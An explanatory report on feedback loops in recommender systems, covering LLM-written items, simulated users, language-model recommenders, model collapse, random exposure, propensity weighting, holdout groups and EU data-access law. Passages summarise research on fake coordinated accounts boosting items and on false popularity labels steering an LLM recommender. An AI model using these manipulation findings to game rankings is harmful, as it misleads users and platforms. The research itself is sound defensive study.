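Suppose a viewer likes fast films and doesn't care whether they are dark or cheerful. Her first few favourites happen to be fast and dark, so the recommender keeps offering her fast, dark films, and she enjoys them all. She never finds out which quality she is responding to. If she later has to choose between a fast comedy and a slow, dark drama without the recommender, she can only guess which she would enjoy. If she had been choosing her own films all along, she might have sat through a few slow, dark ones and learned that she likes films for their speed.

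To test the idea, Rafieian and Zuo used real MovieLens ratings to simulate users. They picked people who had rated many films and set aside 20 of the films each person had rated. Simulated users then chose among those 20, and the person's actual rating measured how good each choice was. Some simulated users followed a recommender, while others chose for themselves and learned from the results.

In the long run, the followers got better films than even independent users who knew their own tastes perfectly. A recommender can use other people's reactions to predict qualities that nobody can see before watching, such as whether the ending works. Users can't learn these qualities from knowing their own tastes, so depending on the recommender was sensible in this model.

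Rafieian and Zuo then asked how well the followers would have done at each point if they had had to choose alone. They would have done worse than the independent users, because they had learned less about what they liked. Dependence could therefore reinforce itself, since people who know less about their own tastes gain more from following advice.

Making the recommender unavailable at random for a small part of the time reduced the problem. Users then learned almost as much as those who always chose alone, and the quality of what they watched fell only a little.

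The study combines real ratings with simulated learning. Actual viewers also learn about their tastes from friends, reviews and films they saw before joining, and a good recommender may introduce them to things they would never have tried. The followers in the model fail to gain knowledge they would have gained by choosing for themselves, rather than losing a skill.

The simulation and the five experiments therefore provide little evidence that long use of recommenders weakens people's taste or their ability to discover things. Testing this would require measuring how well people choose unaided before and after months of using a recommender, and comparing them with people who had none during that time. The test would have to measure how much people liked what they chose, because measuring how closely their choices matched the recommender's would make people who had merely learned to imitate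 it seem to have the best taste.

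## What changes when language models write, choose or recommend?

In the loops described so far, people made the items and responded to them, while software chose what to show. Language models can now write the items, respond to them in place of people, and make the recommendations. In each role, they add records that an operator could mistake for evidence of what people want.

### Machine-written items

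A recommender that reads descriptions can respond to how they are written as well as to what they describe. Dai, Zhou and colleagues found this in retrievers, programs that look for the texts most relevant to a search, in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They had language models rewrite about 115,000 scientific abstracts and Wikipedia texts without changing the meaning, mixed the copies with the originals and ran the same searches on both. Retrievers built on neural networks tended to rank the copies higher, which Dai and colleagues called source bias.

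Some of the same researchers then tested recommenders. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite Amazon's descriptions of health, beauty and sports products. Using only the original descriptions, they trained four recommenders to predict which product a person would review next, pairing each with two text-reading components in turn. When the recommenders later ranked both versions, the rewritten one did better in 21 of the 24 combinations of recommender, component and product type. The researchers' colleagues judged 150 examples by hand and showed no such preference.

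Zhou and colleagues then simulated ten rounds of clicks and retraining. Suppose the recommender puts the machine-written version first 60 per cent of the time, and people click on whichever comes first. The next model trains on data in which 60 per cent of the clicks went to machine-written text, although nobody preferred it. In the simulation, the recommenders' bias towards machine-written text grew from round to round and then levelled off. Even some recommenders that had started out ranking the originals higher developed this bias.

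In the main simulation, users looked only at the top item, so the recommender's preference directly affected which items got clicks. The effect would be weaker with real people who look further down the list. Three other click models gave a similar pattern, but the study had no live users.

Later work on search found the same bias but gave a different explanation for it. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced it in four retrievers, all trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages marked as relevant. Without that training, retrievers showed no consistent preference, so the bias isn't built into neural retrievers. One of them, Contriever, favoured human text on both test collections before the training and machine text on both afterwards. Training on machine-written texts also produced a strong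 preference for them, which supports one step of the loop that Zhou and colleagues simulated.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every collection, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use more specific words than other passages, and so does machine-written text. Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn from the labels to favour these qualities, and so come to favour machine-written text too.

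Fluency alone explains little of the bias, however. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributed it to retrievers giving higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word is easy to predict. In the data of Huang and colleagues, perplexity accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in retrievers' scores, and a separate test by Xion and Nejdl also weakens this explanation. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias either by balancing the training examples or by removing the relevant component from the retriever's representation of each text.

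A collaborative filter can't have this bias directly, because it doesn't read the text, but it could pick up the bias from clicks that another program's ranking influenced.

On real platforms, readers may also like machine-written text. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analysed 559,149 posts and found that those that looked more machine-written got more engagement than the same authors' other posts. The analysis can't separate readers' taste from the effect of the feed, which would also raise engagement with these posts if it ranked them higher.

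### Simulated users

Researchers can test a recommender without people by giving a language model a profile and a viewing or shopping history, showing it some recommendations and recording its choices. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) explains that simulated users, unlike past records, can respond to new items, and that testing on them costs less than an A/B test and doesn't annoy real users. Some developers also use simulated responses to train recommenders. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) mentions a news simulator intended for training them without any real interactions.

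A test with simulated users can confirm that a recommender works for users who behave as specified. In *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025), for example, the simulated user's instructions include the item it is supposed to want. Success shows that the recommender can find that item through conversation, but not that a person would want it. The researchers acknowledge a gap between simulated and real users.

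A simulated user may not behave as specified. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* reports that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changed what the user preferred, which affected the satisfaction scores.

In comparisons with real choices, simulated choices have often been inaccurate. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used records of 31,865 shopping sessions and found that language models without special training couldn't accurately reproduce shoppers' next actions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which simulated users gave poor estimates of how well AI assistants performed with real users.

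*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) shows one way this goes wrong. It uses conversations between a sales chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, some of whom later paid. At several points in each conversation, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A second model rated the real and simulated messages on the same scale, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

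The simulator overstated interest by only 0.09 points for people who later paid, but by 0.40 points for people who didn't. Those who didn't pay resisted in 25 per cent of their real messages but only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to about a fifth of its previous size. It hardly narrowed the difference in error between the two groups, because the simulator now made the eventual buyers too reluctant.

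The study concerns sales, but a recommender tested on simulated viewers who rarely leave could have the same problem. Suppose a cautious ranking keeps 90 of 100 real viewers, who watch for 15 minutes each, and a pushy one keeps 60, who watch for 20 minutes each. The cautious ranking gets more viewing, 1,350 minutes against 1,200. If 100 simulated viewers watch for the same times but never leave, the pushy ranking appears better, with 2,000 minutes against 1,500.

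Other researchers are more optimistic. *SimGym* (2026) based language-model shoppers on real traffic, had them browse live shops, and reports that they reliably predicted the results of A/B tests. *Mirroring Users* (2025) brought simulated users closer to real preferences by training them on feedback from recommender systems.

That training can improve predictions of what people will do on the platform without revealing what they would have done otherwise. For example, a simulator that reproduces film A's click rate of 15 per cent includes the 5 percentage points that came from the film's prominence as well as the clicks that came from people's taste. An operator can use the simulator to predict what people would choose with no recommendations, but the prediction will be a guess based on records that recommendations influenced. *Autonomous Information Seeking* lists matching people's causal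 responses as a criterion for a faithful simulator. Checking that requires experiments on real people.

### Automated accounts

An operator knows that its simulated users aren't people, but it may mistake clicks and plays from automated accounts on a live platform for real interest. If the ranking rewards activity, these accounts can push an item into other people's recommendations.

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated this with 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of which a coordinated group of accounts was trying to promote. It ran each simulation with and without the group's activity and measured how much that activity increased the promoted items' share of everyone else's recommendations. The table shows the increase in percentage points for three collections of real histories.

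| How the system ranked items | News (MIND) | Films (MovieLens) | Music (Last.fm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| By popularity | 2.6 | 14.1 | 47.0 |
| By a mix of popularity, personal match and other signals | 8.4 | 15.6 | 39.4 |

Random ranking protects the list because it doesn't depend on what the automated accounts do. Under the other two rankings, ordinary users see the items the accounts promoted, and some click on them, which adds their clicks to the log. If an operator later deletes the accounts' activity, the log will still contain these real clicks, which people made only because the accounts had raised the items.

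In a separate test, a more complex recommender was harder to influence. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, barely responded until there were many fake profiles. With fake profiles at a ratio of 25 per cent, the promoted film's share of everyone's recommendations rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Fake profiles that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect. They also needed to interact with popular films, which connected them to real users.

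Making the lists more diverse didn't reliably help and sometimes increased the promoted items' share. Penalising items whose activity came from synchronised accounts worked better, but the simulation assumed that the operator could identify such activity without error. In practice, genuine activity can look synchronised too, as when fans of a band all play a new song on the same evening. The figures don't measure how common manipulation is on real platforms, because the researchers chose the number of accounts, their level of activity and how ordinary users responded.

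### A language model as the recommender

People also ask chatbots what to buy. A language model answers from what it learned in training, from web pages it finds, or both. The training data and web pages include reviews, rankings and discussions of products that earlier recommendations may have made popular.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked systems from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity 80 shopping questions from the Italian market. The questions named no brands and covered sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with and without web search, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured each brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for it on Google. With web search on, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

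Searching the web didn't reduce the effect. With or without it, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers out of every 100. One possible reason is that a model can search for brands it could have named without searching. Of the most popular brands that OpenAI's model mentioned in its travel answers, 45 per cent were already in its first search query, compared with 7 per cent of the least popular. This pattern was much weaker in insurance and not statistically clear in the other two sectors.

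The audit didn't measure quality, and a popular brand may deserve more mentions because it is better or suits more people. Monaco and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which four language models ranked five product pages for each of 24 questions. The researchers kept the content the same while changing the names or the wording on one page.

| Change to the page | Average places gained |
|---|---|
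| Real brand and product names instead of invented ones | 0.44 |
| A less popular real brand instead of an invented one | 0.19 |
| A more popular real brand instead of a less popular one | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| A rewritten text with the same facts | 0.02 (not statistically significant) |

The models favoured names they could recognise, but among real brands the more popular name gave no clear advantage. The popularity effect in the audit must therefore come largely from something other than a preference for famous names, such as which brands the model recalls in the first place. The model can't recall a new company's brand if it didn't exist at the time of training, and it ranks the brand lower even when given a full description. If fewer people then buy from the company and write about it, the next model will have little basis for recommending it either. This would be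 a self-confirming prediction, although Monaco and colleagues didn't follow any brand through a second round of training.

Zhou and colleagues warned that sellers could exploit source bias to gain traffic by having a language model rewrite their descriptions. In the last row of the table, rewrites by OpenAI's model gained almost nothing, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than 0.05 places. The two studies tested very different systems, so source bias in a conventional recommender doesn't imply that a chatbot has it.

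Chatbots can also treat signs of earlier success as evidence of quality. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) raised the apparent prestige of one paper without changing its content. This changed 21.7 per cent of recommendations, and about two-thirds of those changes favoured the more prestigious paper. Swapping prestige between papers changed 39.2 per cent, but most of those changes didn't favour higher prestige, so the larger figure partly reflects disruption from the swap rather than a preference for prestige.

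*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a case in which the model DeepSeek-R1 picked the best of several products and gave sound reasons, but failed to do so when the researchers added false signs of popularity, such as "Amazon's Choice", to a worse product. On Amazon, that phrase is a recommendation, so a chatbot that relies on it treats one recommender's output as evidence for its own recommendation.

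### Model collapse

Developers who train language models on text from the web will increasingly train them on the output of earlier models. If this happens repeatedly, the models' output can lose variety and drift from the original data. Researchers call this model collapse.

Suppose a model learns from 100 film reviews, one of them about an opera film, and then writes 100 new reviews by drawing topics at random in the same proportions. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the new reviews is about opera. If the next model learns only from the new reviews, it will never write about opera. If the developer keeps the original 100 reviews in the training data, opera may become rarer in that data but can't disappear from it.

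The way a model chooses its output can also amplify a bias. If 60 per cent of the reviews it learned from are favourable, a model that draws verdicts at random in the proportions it learned will write about 60 per cent favourable reviews, but one that always gives the most likely verdict will write only favourable ones. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that how much a bias grows is closely linked to whether a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data.

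A similar loss of variety may occur without retraining. Graphite, a search-engine optimisation firm, simulated chatbots that could find and cite articles they had written. It reports that a single chatbot-written article could make variety collapse, because the chatbots cited their own work disproportionately. This evidence comes only from simulations, and the firm has a commercial interest in how chatbots choose their sources.

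A recommender's loop differs from this because people respond at every step. They can skip a bad suggestion or search for something else. In the Music Lab experiment, listeners restored the best song after researchers had put it at the bottom of the chart. But people can respond only to what they see, and some respond by leaving. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* points out that if a model serves one group badly, its members will send fewer queries, and the next model will have less data about them.

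Training on simulated users removes much of this protection. If one language model writes the videos' descriptions and another simulates the viewers, the training loop includes no real person who could get bored. The operator then has to keep adding responses from real people, for the same reason that a developer has to keep the original reviews.

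## How can a recommender find out what people would choose without it?

Lanier wanted an "observatory" that could tell "what recommendations would work had it not intervened". This combines two questions. The first is which items people respond to best when a service shows them, which an operator can answer by showing items at random. The second is what people choose when the service recommends nothing. To answer that, the operator needs a group of people who get no recommendations.

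Suppose the service picks three groups of 1,000 viewers at random to test the two films from the earlier example. It shows the first group film A in an ordinary slot, and 100 people click on it. It shows the second group film B in an ordinary slot, and 120 people click on it. The third group gets no recommendations, only a search box, and 70 people look up A while 20 look up B. Film B does better when the service shows it, but more people choose A unprompted. Recommending B also makes more difference, because it raises B's audience by 10 percentage points, from 2 to 12 per cent, while recommending A raises A's by 3, from 7 to 10 per cent.

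### Telling 10 per cent from 12

Chen and colleagues list random data as one of the main ways to break the feedback loop. How much of it an operator needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect. By a common standard, a test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. To tell 10 per cent from 12 by that standard, each film needs this many random showings:

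(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,840

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5 and 80 per cent in the standard. The middle bracket measures how much clicks vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the two films' click rates. If the service has 10,000 showings a day and chooses the film at random in 2 per cent of them, each film gets 100 random showings a day, and the test takes 39 days. Telling a click rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent would take only about 200 showings of each film, or two days.

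With these two films, the test loses no clicks, because random showings get clicks 11 per cent of the time, which is better than always showing A. But the operator can't know this beforehand, and in a large catalogue most random choices are poor. If the average film got clicks 3 per cent of the time, the 200 random showings would lose about 14 of the 1,000 daily clicks. Discovering that B is better would gain about 200 clicks a day.

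The test is much harder with thousands of films. With 5,000 films, 200 random showings a day give each film one showing every 25 days, so reaching 3,840 showings of each would take about 263 years. Tastes differ, so the operator would want a separate answer for each kind of viewer. More films also mean more false alarms. If all 5,000 were exactly as good as A, about 125 would still pass the test as better by chance.

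Operators therefore take shortcuts instead of testing every film separately. They can assume that similar films will do about equally well, and use showings of one to learn about another. They can also stop showing clear failures early and use the random showings for more promising films. The first shortcut can lead operators to misjudge films that don't resemble any others. The second brings back a milder form of the original problem, because a good film with an unlucky start gets fewer chances to recover.

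### Correcting for who saw what

An operator with little random data can try to correct its ordinary records. In the earlier example of confounding, half the audience are thriller fans, who click on film A 18 per cent of the time, and the other half click 2 per cent of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 viewers of each kind, and the service shows A in an ordinary slot to 90 per cent of the fans and 10 per cent of the others. It records 162 clicks from 900 fans and 2 from 100 others, for a total of 164 clicks in 1,000 showings. That is a click rate of 16.4 per cent, although the average for the whole audience is 10 per cent.

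Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the probability p that the service would show the film to that viewer. If N is the total number of viewers:

estimated click rate = (1/N) × the sum of (click / p) over everyone who saw the film

A fan's click now counts as about 1.1 clicks, and a click from anyone else counts as 10:

(162/0.9 + 2/0.1) / 2,000 = (180 + 20) / 2,000 = 10 per cent

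The few non-fans who saw the film stand in for the many who didn't.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested how much such a correction matters, using a version of a MovieLens collection in which they knew every rating. They revealed about 5 per cent of the ratings, in a pattern that imitated the ones people volunteer, and compared two flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some films that people would give one star, and the other predicted five stars for the same number of films that people would give four. The first predictor's true average error was about four times as large, at 0.102 stars against 0.026. But people rarely rate films they dislike, so most of its mistakes were on ratings that had not been revealed. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave errors of 0.011 for the first predictor and 0.173 for the second, which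 made the worse one look far better, while weighting the ratings recovered the true figures.

Schnabel and colleagues knew the exact probabilities in this test. An operator also knows them if its system chooses at random what to show, but has to estimate them if users choose what to watch or rate.

Weighting also makes estimates less stable. If the service showed film A to only one non-fan in 1,000, a single person would represent all the non-fans, and that person's click would add 50 percentage points to the estimate.

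If the probability is zero, the method fails completely, because there is no record to weight. Suppose the operator of the service that stopped showing film B uses its recent log to estimate how B would do if everyone saw it. The log contains no clicks on B, so the estimate is zero, when the right answer is 12 per cent. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the error equals the average result of the choices missing from the log. A longer log of the same kind therefore doesn't reduce it.

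The gap can also make a bad recommender look good. If the operator counts losses instead of clicks, a missing record counts as no loss. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, the old system would never have made 60 per cent of a new recommender's choices, so the new recommender can appear to have an average loss of 0.1 when its true average loss is 0.7.

They examine three remedies. The operator can rule out items that the old system never showed, estimate how those items would do from the results of other items, or consider only new recommenders that seldom choose them. The last worked particularly well in their experiments. These remedies make it safer to use old records to choose the next recommender, but none of them measures film B's click rate, because that requires showing the film to someone.

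### Correcting the loop at each retraining

A recommender that retrains repeatedly needs a correction at every round. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, propose one that relies on how the loop works. Past clicks affect the next recommendations only through the system's estimates of users' tastes. The operator has those estimates, and can calculate how likely they made each recommendation. It can therefore remove their influence by giving each record the weight:

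1 / P(the service shows this item to this user in round s, given its estimates after round s − 1)

For example, suppose the service uses its latest estimates to show a viewer film A 95 per cent of the time and film B 5 per cent of the time. Each record of B then counts as 20, and each record of A as about 1.05. On average, the two films have equal weight in training the next model, as they would if the service had shown them equally often.

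Many services never recommend the same item to the same person twice, so the probability drops to zero after the first showing. In those later rounds, the method reuses the earlier record and gives it extra weight. Krauth and colleagues prove that the corrected measure that guides training is right on average, under three assumptions:

1. Recommending an item to one person doesn't affect other people's ratings, or ratings of other items, in the same round.
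2. The effect of recommending an item to a person stays the same over time.
3. In at least one round, the service had some chance of recommending each item to each user.

The third assumption again excludes the greedy service, and the second excludes the viewer who came to like crime series after a winter of recommendations. Krauth and colleagues say the method can be extended to tastes that vary with time, but in their causal model, recommendations never change tastes. The method can therefore correct mistaken estimates of what people like, but it can't show whether they like it because of the recommendations.

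The method was tested only in simulations. In one, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it cut the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reached 1.896. In two others, it also improved on uncorrected training, but a model that learned from randomly chosen items did even better in most cases.

The two further simulations also measured how much users' recommendations overlapped. The correction reduced the overlap in one simulation but increased it in the other, which followed Chaney's design. Training on random data also increased the overlap there. Removing the loop therefore doesn't always reduce the overlap, and some of it must come from the algorithm or the amount of data.

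### What random exposure has revealed

To show how volunteered ratings differ from ratings of random items, Chen and colleagues cite a 2006 survey on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) analysed the survey's ratings from 5,400 listeners, who each rated ten songs that the researchers had drawn at random from a set of 1,000.

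*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis of the same survey, helps explain why people volunteer so many high ratings. In the survey, 94 per cent of listeners said they very often rated songs they loved, and 78 per cent said the same of songs they hated, but only 37 per cent did for songs they felt neutral about. Listeners could also steer their stations towards music they liked. The high ratings therefore don't show that LaunchCast had misjudged anyone, but an operator who took them as typical of all 1,000 songs would have greatly overestimated how much people liked the other songs.

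The choice of test also changed which prediction method did best. Marlin and Zemel trained several methods on ratings that listeners had volunteered. On other volunteered ratings, the most accurate method was a plain model that sorted listeners into groups with similar tastes. On the random songs, that model did worse than two versions of it that also estimated how a listener's opinion of a song affected the chance of rating it. An operator who tested only on volunteered ratings would have picked a worse method for songs that listeners hadn't already chosen, which are the ones a recommender is supposed to help with. Meta also surveyed people about their interest in videos, but only videos that its recommender had already picked.

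A listener who rates a 30-second clip for a survey may react differently from one who is choosing music. Instead of asking for ratings, the video app Kuaishou recorded users' behaviour. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how, for about two weeks in 2022, the app replaced some recommended videos with random ones from a pool of 7,583 without telling users. The app recorded 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time.

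The table compares this log with others that researchers can use. The last column gives the number of random showings or ratings per item.

| Log | Items | Random showings or ratings | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo news, first version | 271 | 45.8 million | 169,000 |
| Yahoo news, second version | 652 | 27.8 million | 42,600 |
| Open Bandit | 80 | 2.7 million | 33,600 |
| KuaiRand | 7,583 | 1.2 million | 156 |
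| Yahoo music | 1,000 | 54,000 | 54 |
| Coat | 300 | 4,640 | 15 |

The first three logs have enough showings for researchers to distinguish a click rate of 10 per cent from one of 12 per cent, but they cover few items and don't identify users, so researchers can't use them to study how people's tastes differ. KuaiRand identifies each user by a number, but with 156 showings of each video, researchers can distinguish a click rate of 10 per cent only from one of about 22 per cent or more. It also over-represents frequent users, because Gao and colleagues kept only the 27,285 people, out of more than 200,000, who had seen at least ten random videos.

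### The price of a regular slot

Those logs came from temporary studies, but an operator can also explore all the time. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Google (2023) measured the downside of doing this on an unnamed platform with billions of users. They reserved one place among each user's recommendations for new or little-seen uploads. A program picked uploads whose descriptions suited the user, rather than purely at random, and favoured those that did well in early showings while still giving a chance to ones whose appeal was still uncertain. Once enough people had watched an upload, it left the reserved place and had to compete with everything else.

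Over a month, users with the reserved place spent 0.12 per cent less time on the platform than users without it, but 5.5 per cent more time on uploads from small creators. The number of uploads shown more than 1,000 times a day rose by 7.2 per cent. Creators also began to upload more.

An ordinary A/B test would have measured the downside of exploration but missed most of the benefit, because both groups would have shared its discoveries. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each group its own users and its own uploads. This is one of the designs that Brennan and colleagues compared.

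In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same design on a short-video platform and followed the videos for three months after they left the reserved places. About 50 per cent more videos went on to get at least 10,000 positive responses than in the group without exploration, and the gain was about the same for videos with more than 10 million. Without the reserved places, self-confirming predictions would have kept many of these videos obscure.

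Whether viewers were better off is less certain. To test this, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when more of the catalogue was hidden. The researchers infer that adding good videos through exploration would raise satisfaction. But gaining videos may matter less to people than losing them, and the study measured satisfaction by predicting how users would answer a survey. Exploration can also affect tastes. In Jiang's model, a little exploration made the viewer's interests change faster.

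### Groups that get no recommendations

In the Google experiments, the ordinary recommender still filled all the other places, so the results show which videos do well when the service shows them, but not what people would choose unprompted. To learn that, an operator needs a holdout group, a random sample of users who get no recommendations. The Latin American shopping site in the 2012 experiment had one, but the published results compared how many pages people viewed. To learn what people choose unprompted, the operator would have to compare which products the two groups bought.

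A holdout need not greatly reduce total viewing time. In Kalra's experiment, random feeds cut people's time on the platform by 35 per cent. If removing recommendations had as strong an effect, a holdout of 1 per cent of users would reduce total viewing time by about 0.35 per cent, roughly three times the loss from Google's reserved place.

Deciding what the group should see instead is harder. An online shop can show them only a search box and a list of departments. A video feed has to put something first, and newest-first or alphabetical order favours some videos over others. Random order favours none, but it still prompts people to watch videos they would never have looked for. The operator of a feed can therefore compare how people respond to different orderings, but can't fully observe what they would choose unprompted.

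The operator also has to keep track of people who leave. If those who depend most on recommendations leave, the people who remain will be unusually good at finding things for themselves. The comparison is fair only if it includes everyone the operator assigned to the group.

Some services can get an approximate answer more easily from their ordinary records. *Yambda-5B* (2025) is a public log from Yandex's music service that marks whether a listener found each track independently or through a recommendation. Recommendations accounted for 48.7 per cent of 4.6 billion listens but 42.3 per cent of likes. That is about 2.2 likes per 100 listens for tracks people found themselves and 1.7 for recommended ones.

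*Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (2021) describes two studies of Spotify that used such self-directed listening as a baseline. In one, listeners' own choices favoured male artists slightly more than the recommendations did. In the other, people listened to less varied music through recommendations than on their own. The recommender therefore seemed to narrow what people heard, but didn't seem to be the main source of the preference for male artists.

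This baseline is weaker than a holdout. Listeners decide when to search and when to let the service choose, so the two kinds of listening may reflect different moods or occasions. As on Amazon, people may also search for something because it was recommended to them earlier.

### Access for outsiders under EU law

Operators control all of these methods and decide whether anyone else sees the results. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users and researchers some access of their own. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026, the European Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of services covered by these rules, classifying ChatGPT as a search engine.

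Article 38 of the Act requires these services to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. Users can switch to that version and compare the results, much as Lanier did by keeping several personas. But a feed without profiling can still rank posts by popularity, which earlier recommendations helped create. Users who choose to switch may also differ from those who don't. Researchers can avoid this selection problem by randomly assigning volunteers to a feed, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.

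Article 40 requires the services to give researchers access to data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, calls this "helpful, but not a perfect solution". Access is for approved researchers who study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. A researcher who wanted to know whether recommendations match people's tastes would have to connect the question to such a risk.

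The law also never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Inverse propensity weighting needs individual records and the probability that each video was shown, so average click rates for each video would be no use. Kuaishou published individual records but kept secret how often it inserted random videos. Article 40 provides only data, so a researcher can't use it to make a platform set up a holdout group.

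The largest services must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), who built a search tool to help people use these documents, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The Commission is reviewing the rules, and on 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week call for comments on how well they have worked and what should change, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). The review also covers the role of outside groups in enforcement.

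### When recommendations have already influenced everyone

These methods don't answer Lanier's objection about people who grew up with recommendations, because the tastes they measure may already be the recommender's work.

This doesn't matter for some decisions. An operator choosing between films A and B for today's viewers needs to know how those viewers respond, however they acquired their tastes. Nobody has ever chosen entirely without outside influence either, since friends, shops and radio stations recommended things long before software did. But neither point helps answer Lanier's larger question of how far the recommender created the tastes it now satisfies.

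New items help a little, because nobody has a history with a song released this morning. A service can show the song at random and measure how people respond before promoting it. The Music Lab experiment used unknown bands for the same reason. But listeners still bring their general tastes, which earlier recommendations may have shaped.

In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both in the Yahoo survey and in ordinary use, and Marlin and colleagues found that the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that the setting affected which songs people rated more than it affected their opinion of each song. But if someone had gradually come to like a song because of LaunchCast, both ratings would reflect that.

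Operators could also compare new users who have seen different recommendations elsewhere. Suppose one rival service has spent years promoting film A, and another has promoted neither A nor film B. If newcomers from both services click on B more often than A when the films are shown at random, their old recommendations probably don't explain the preference. This works only if the services promoted different films, and people who chose different services may already have had different tastes.

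A long-running holdout can reveal influence that wears off after recommendations stop. Suppose crime series make up 30 per cent of a group's viewing when the operator turns off the group's recommendations. The share falls to 24 per cent after six months and 21 per cent after a year, while it stays at 30 per cent for everyone else. If the fall keeps halving every six months, the share will settle near 18 per cent, and the recommendations had been sustaining the other 12 points.

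But if the share stays at 30 per cent, the recommendations may still have had a lasting effect, as with the accounts that users on X kept following. To find out, the operator would have to start the holdout when people join.
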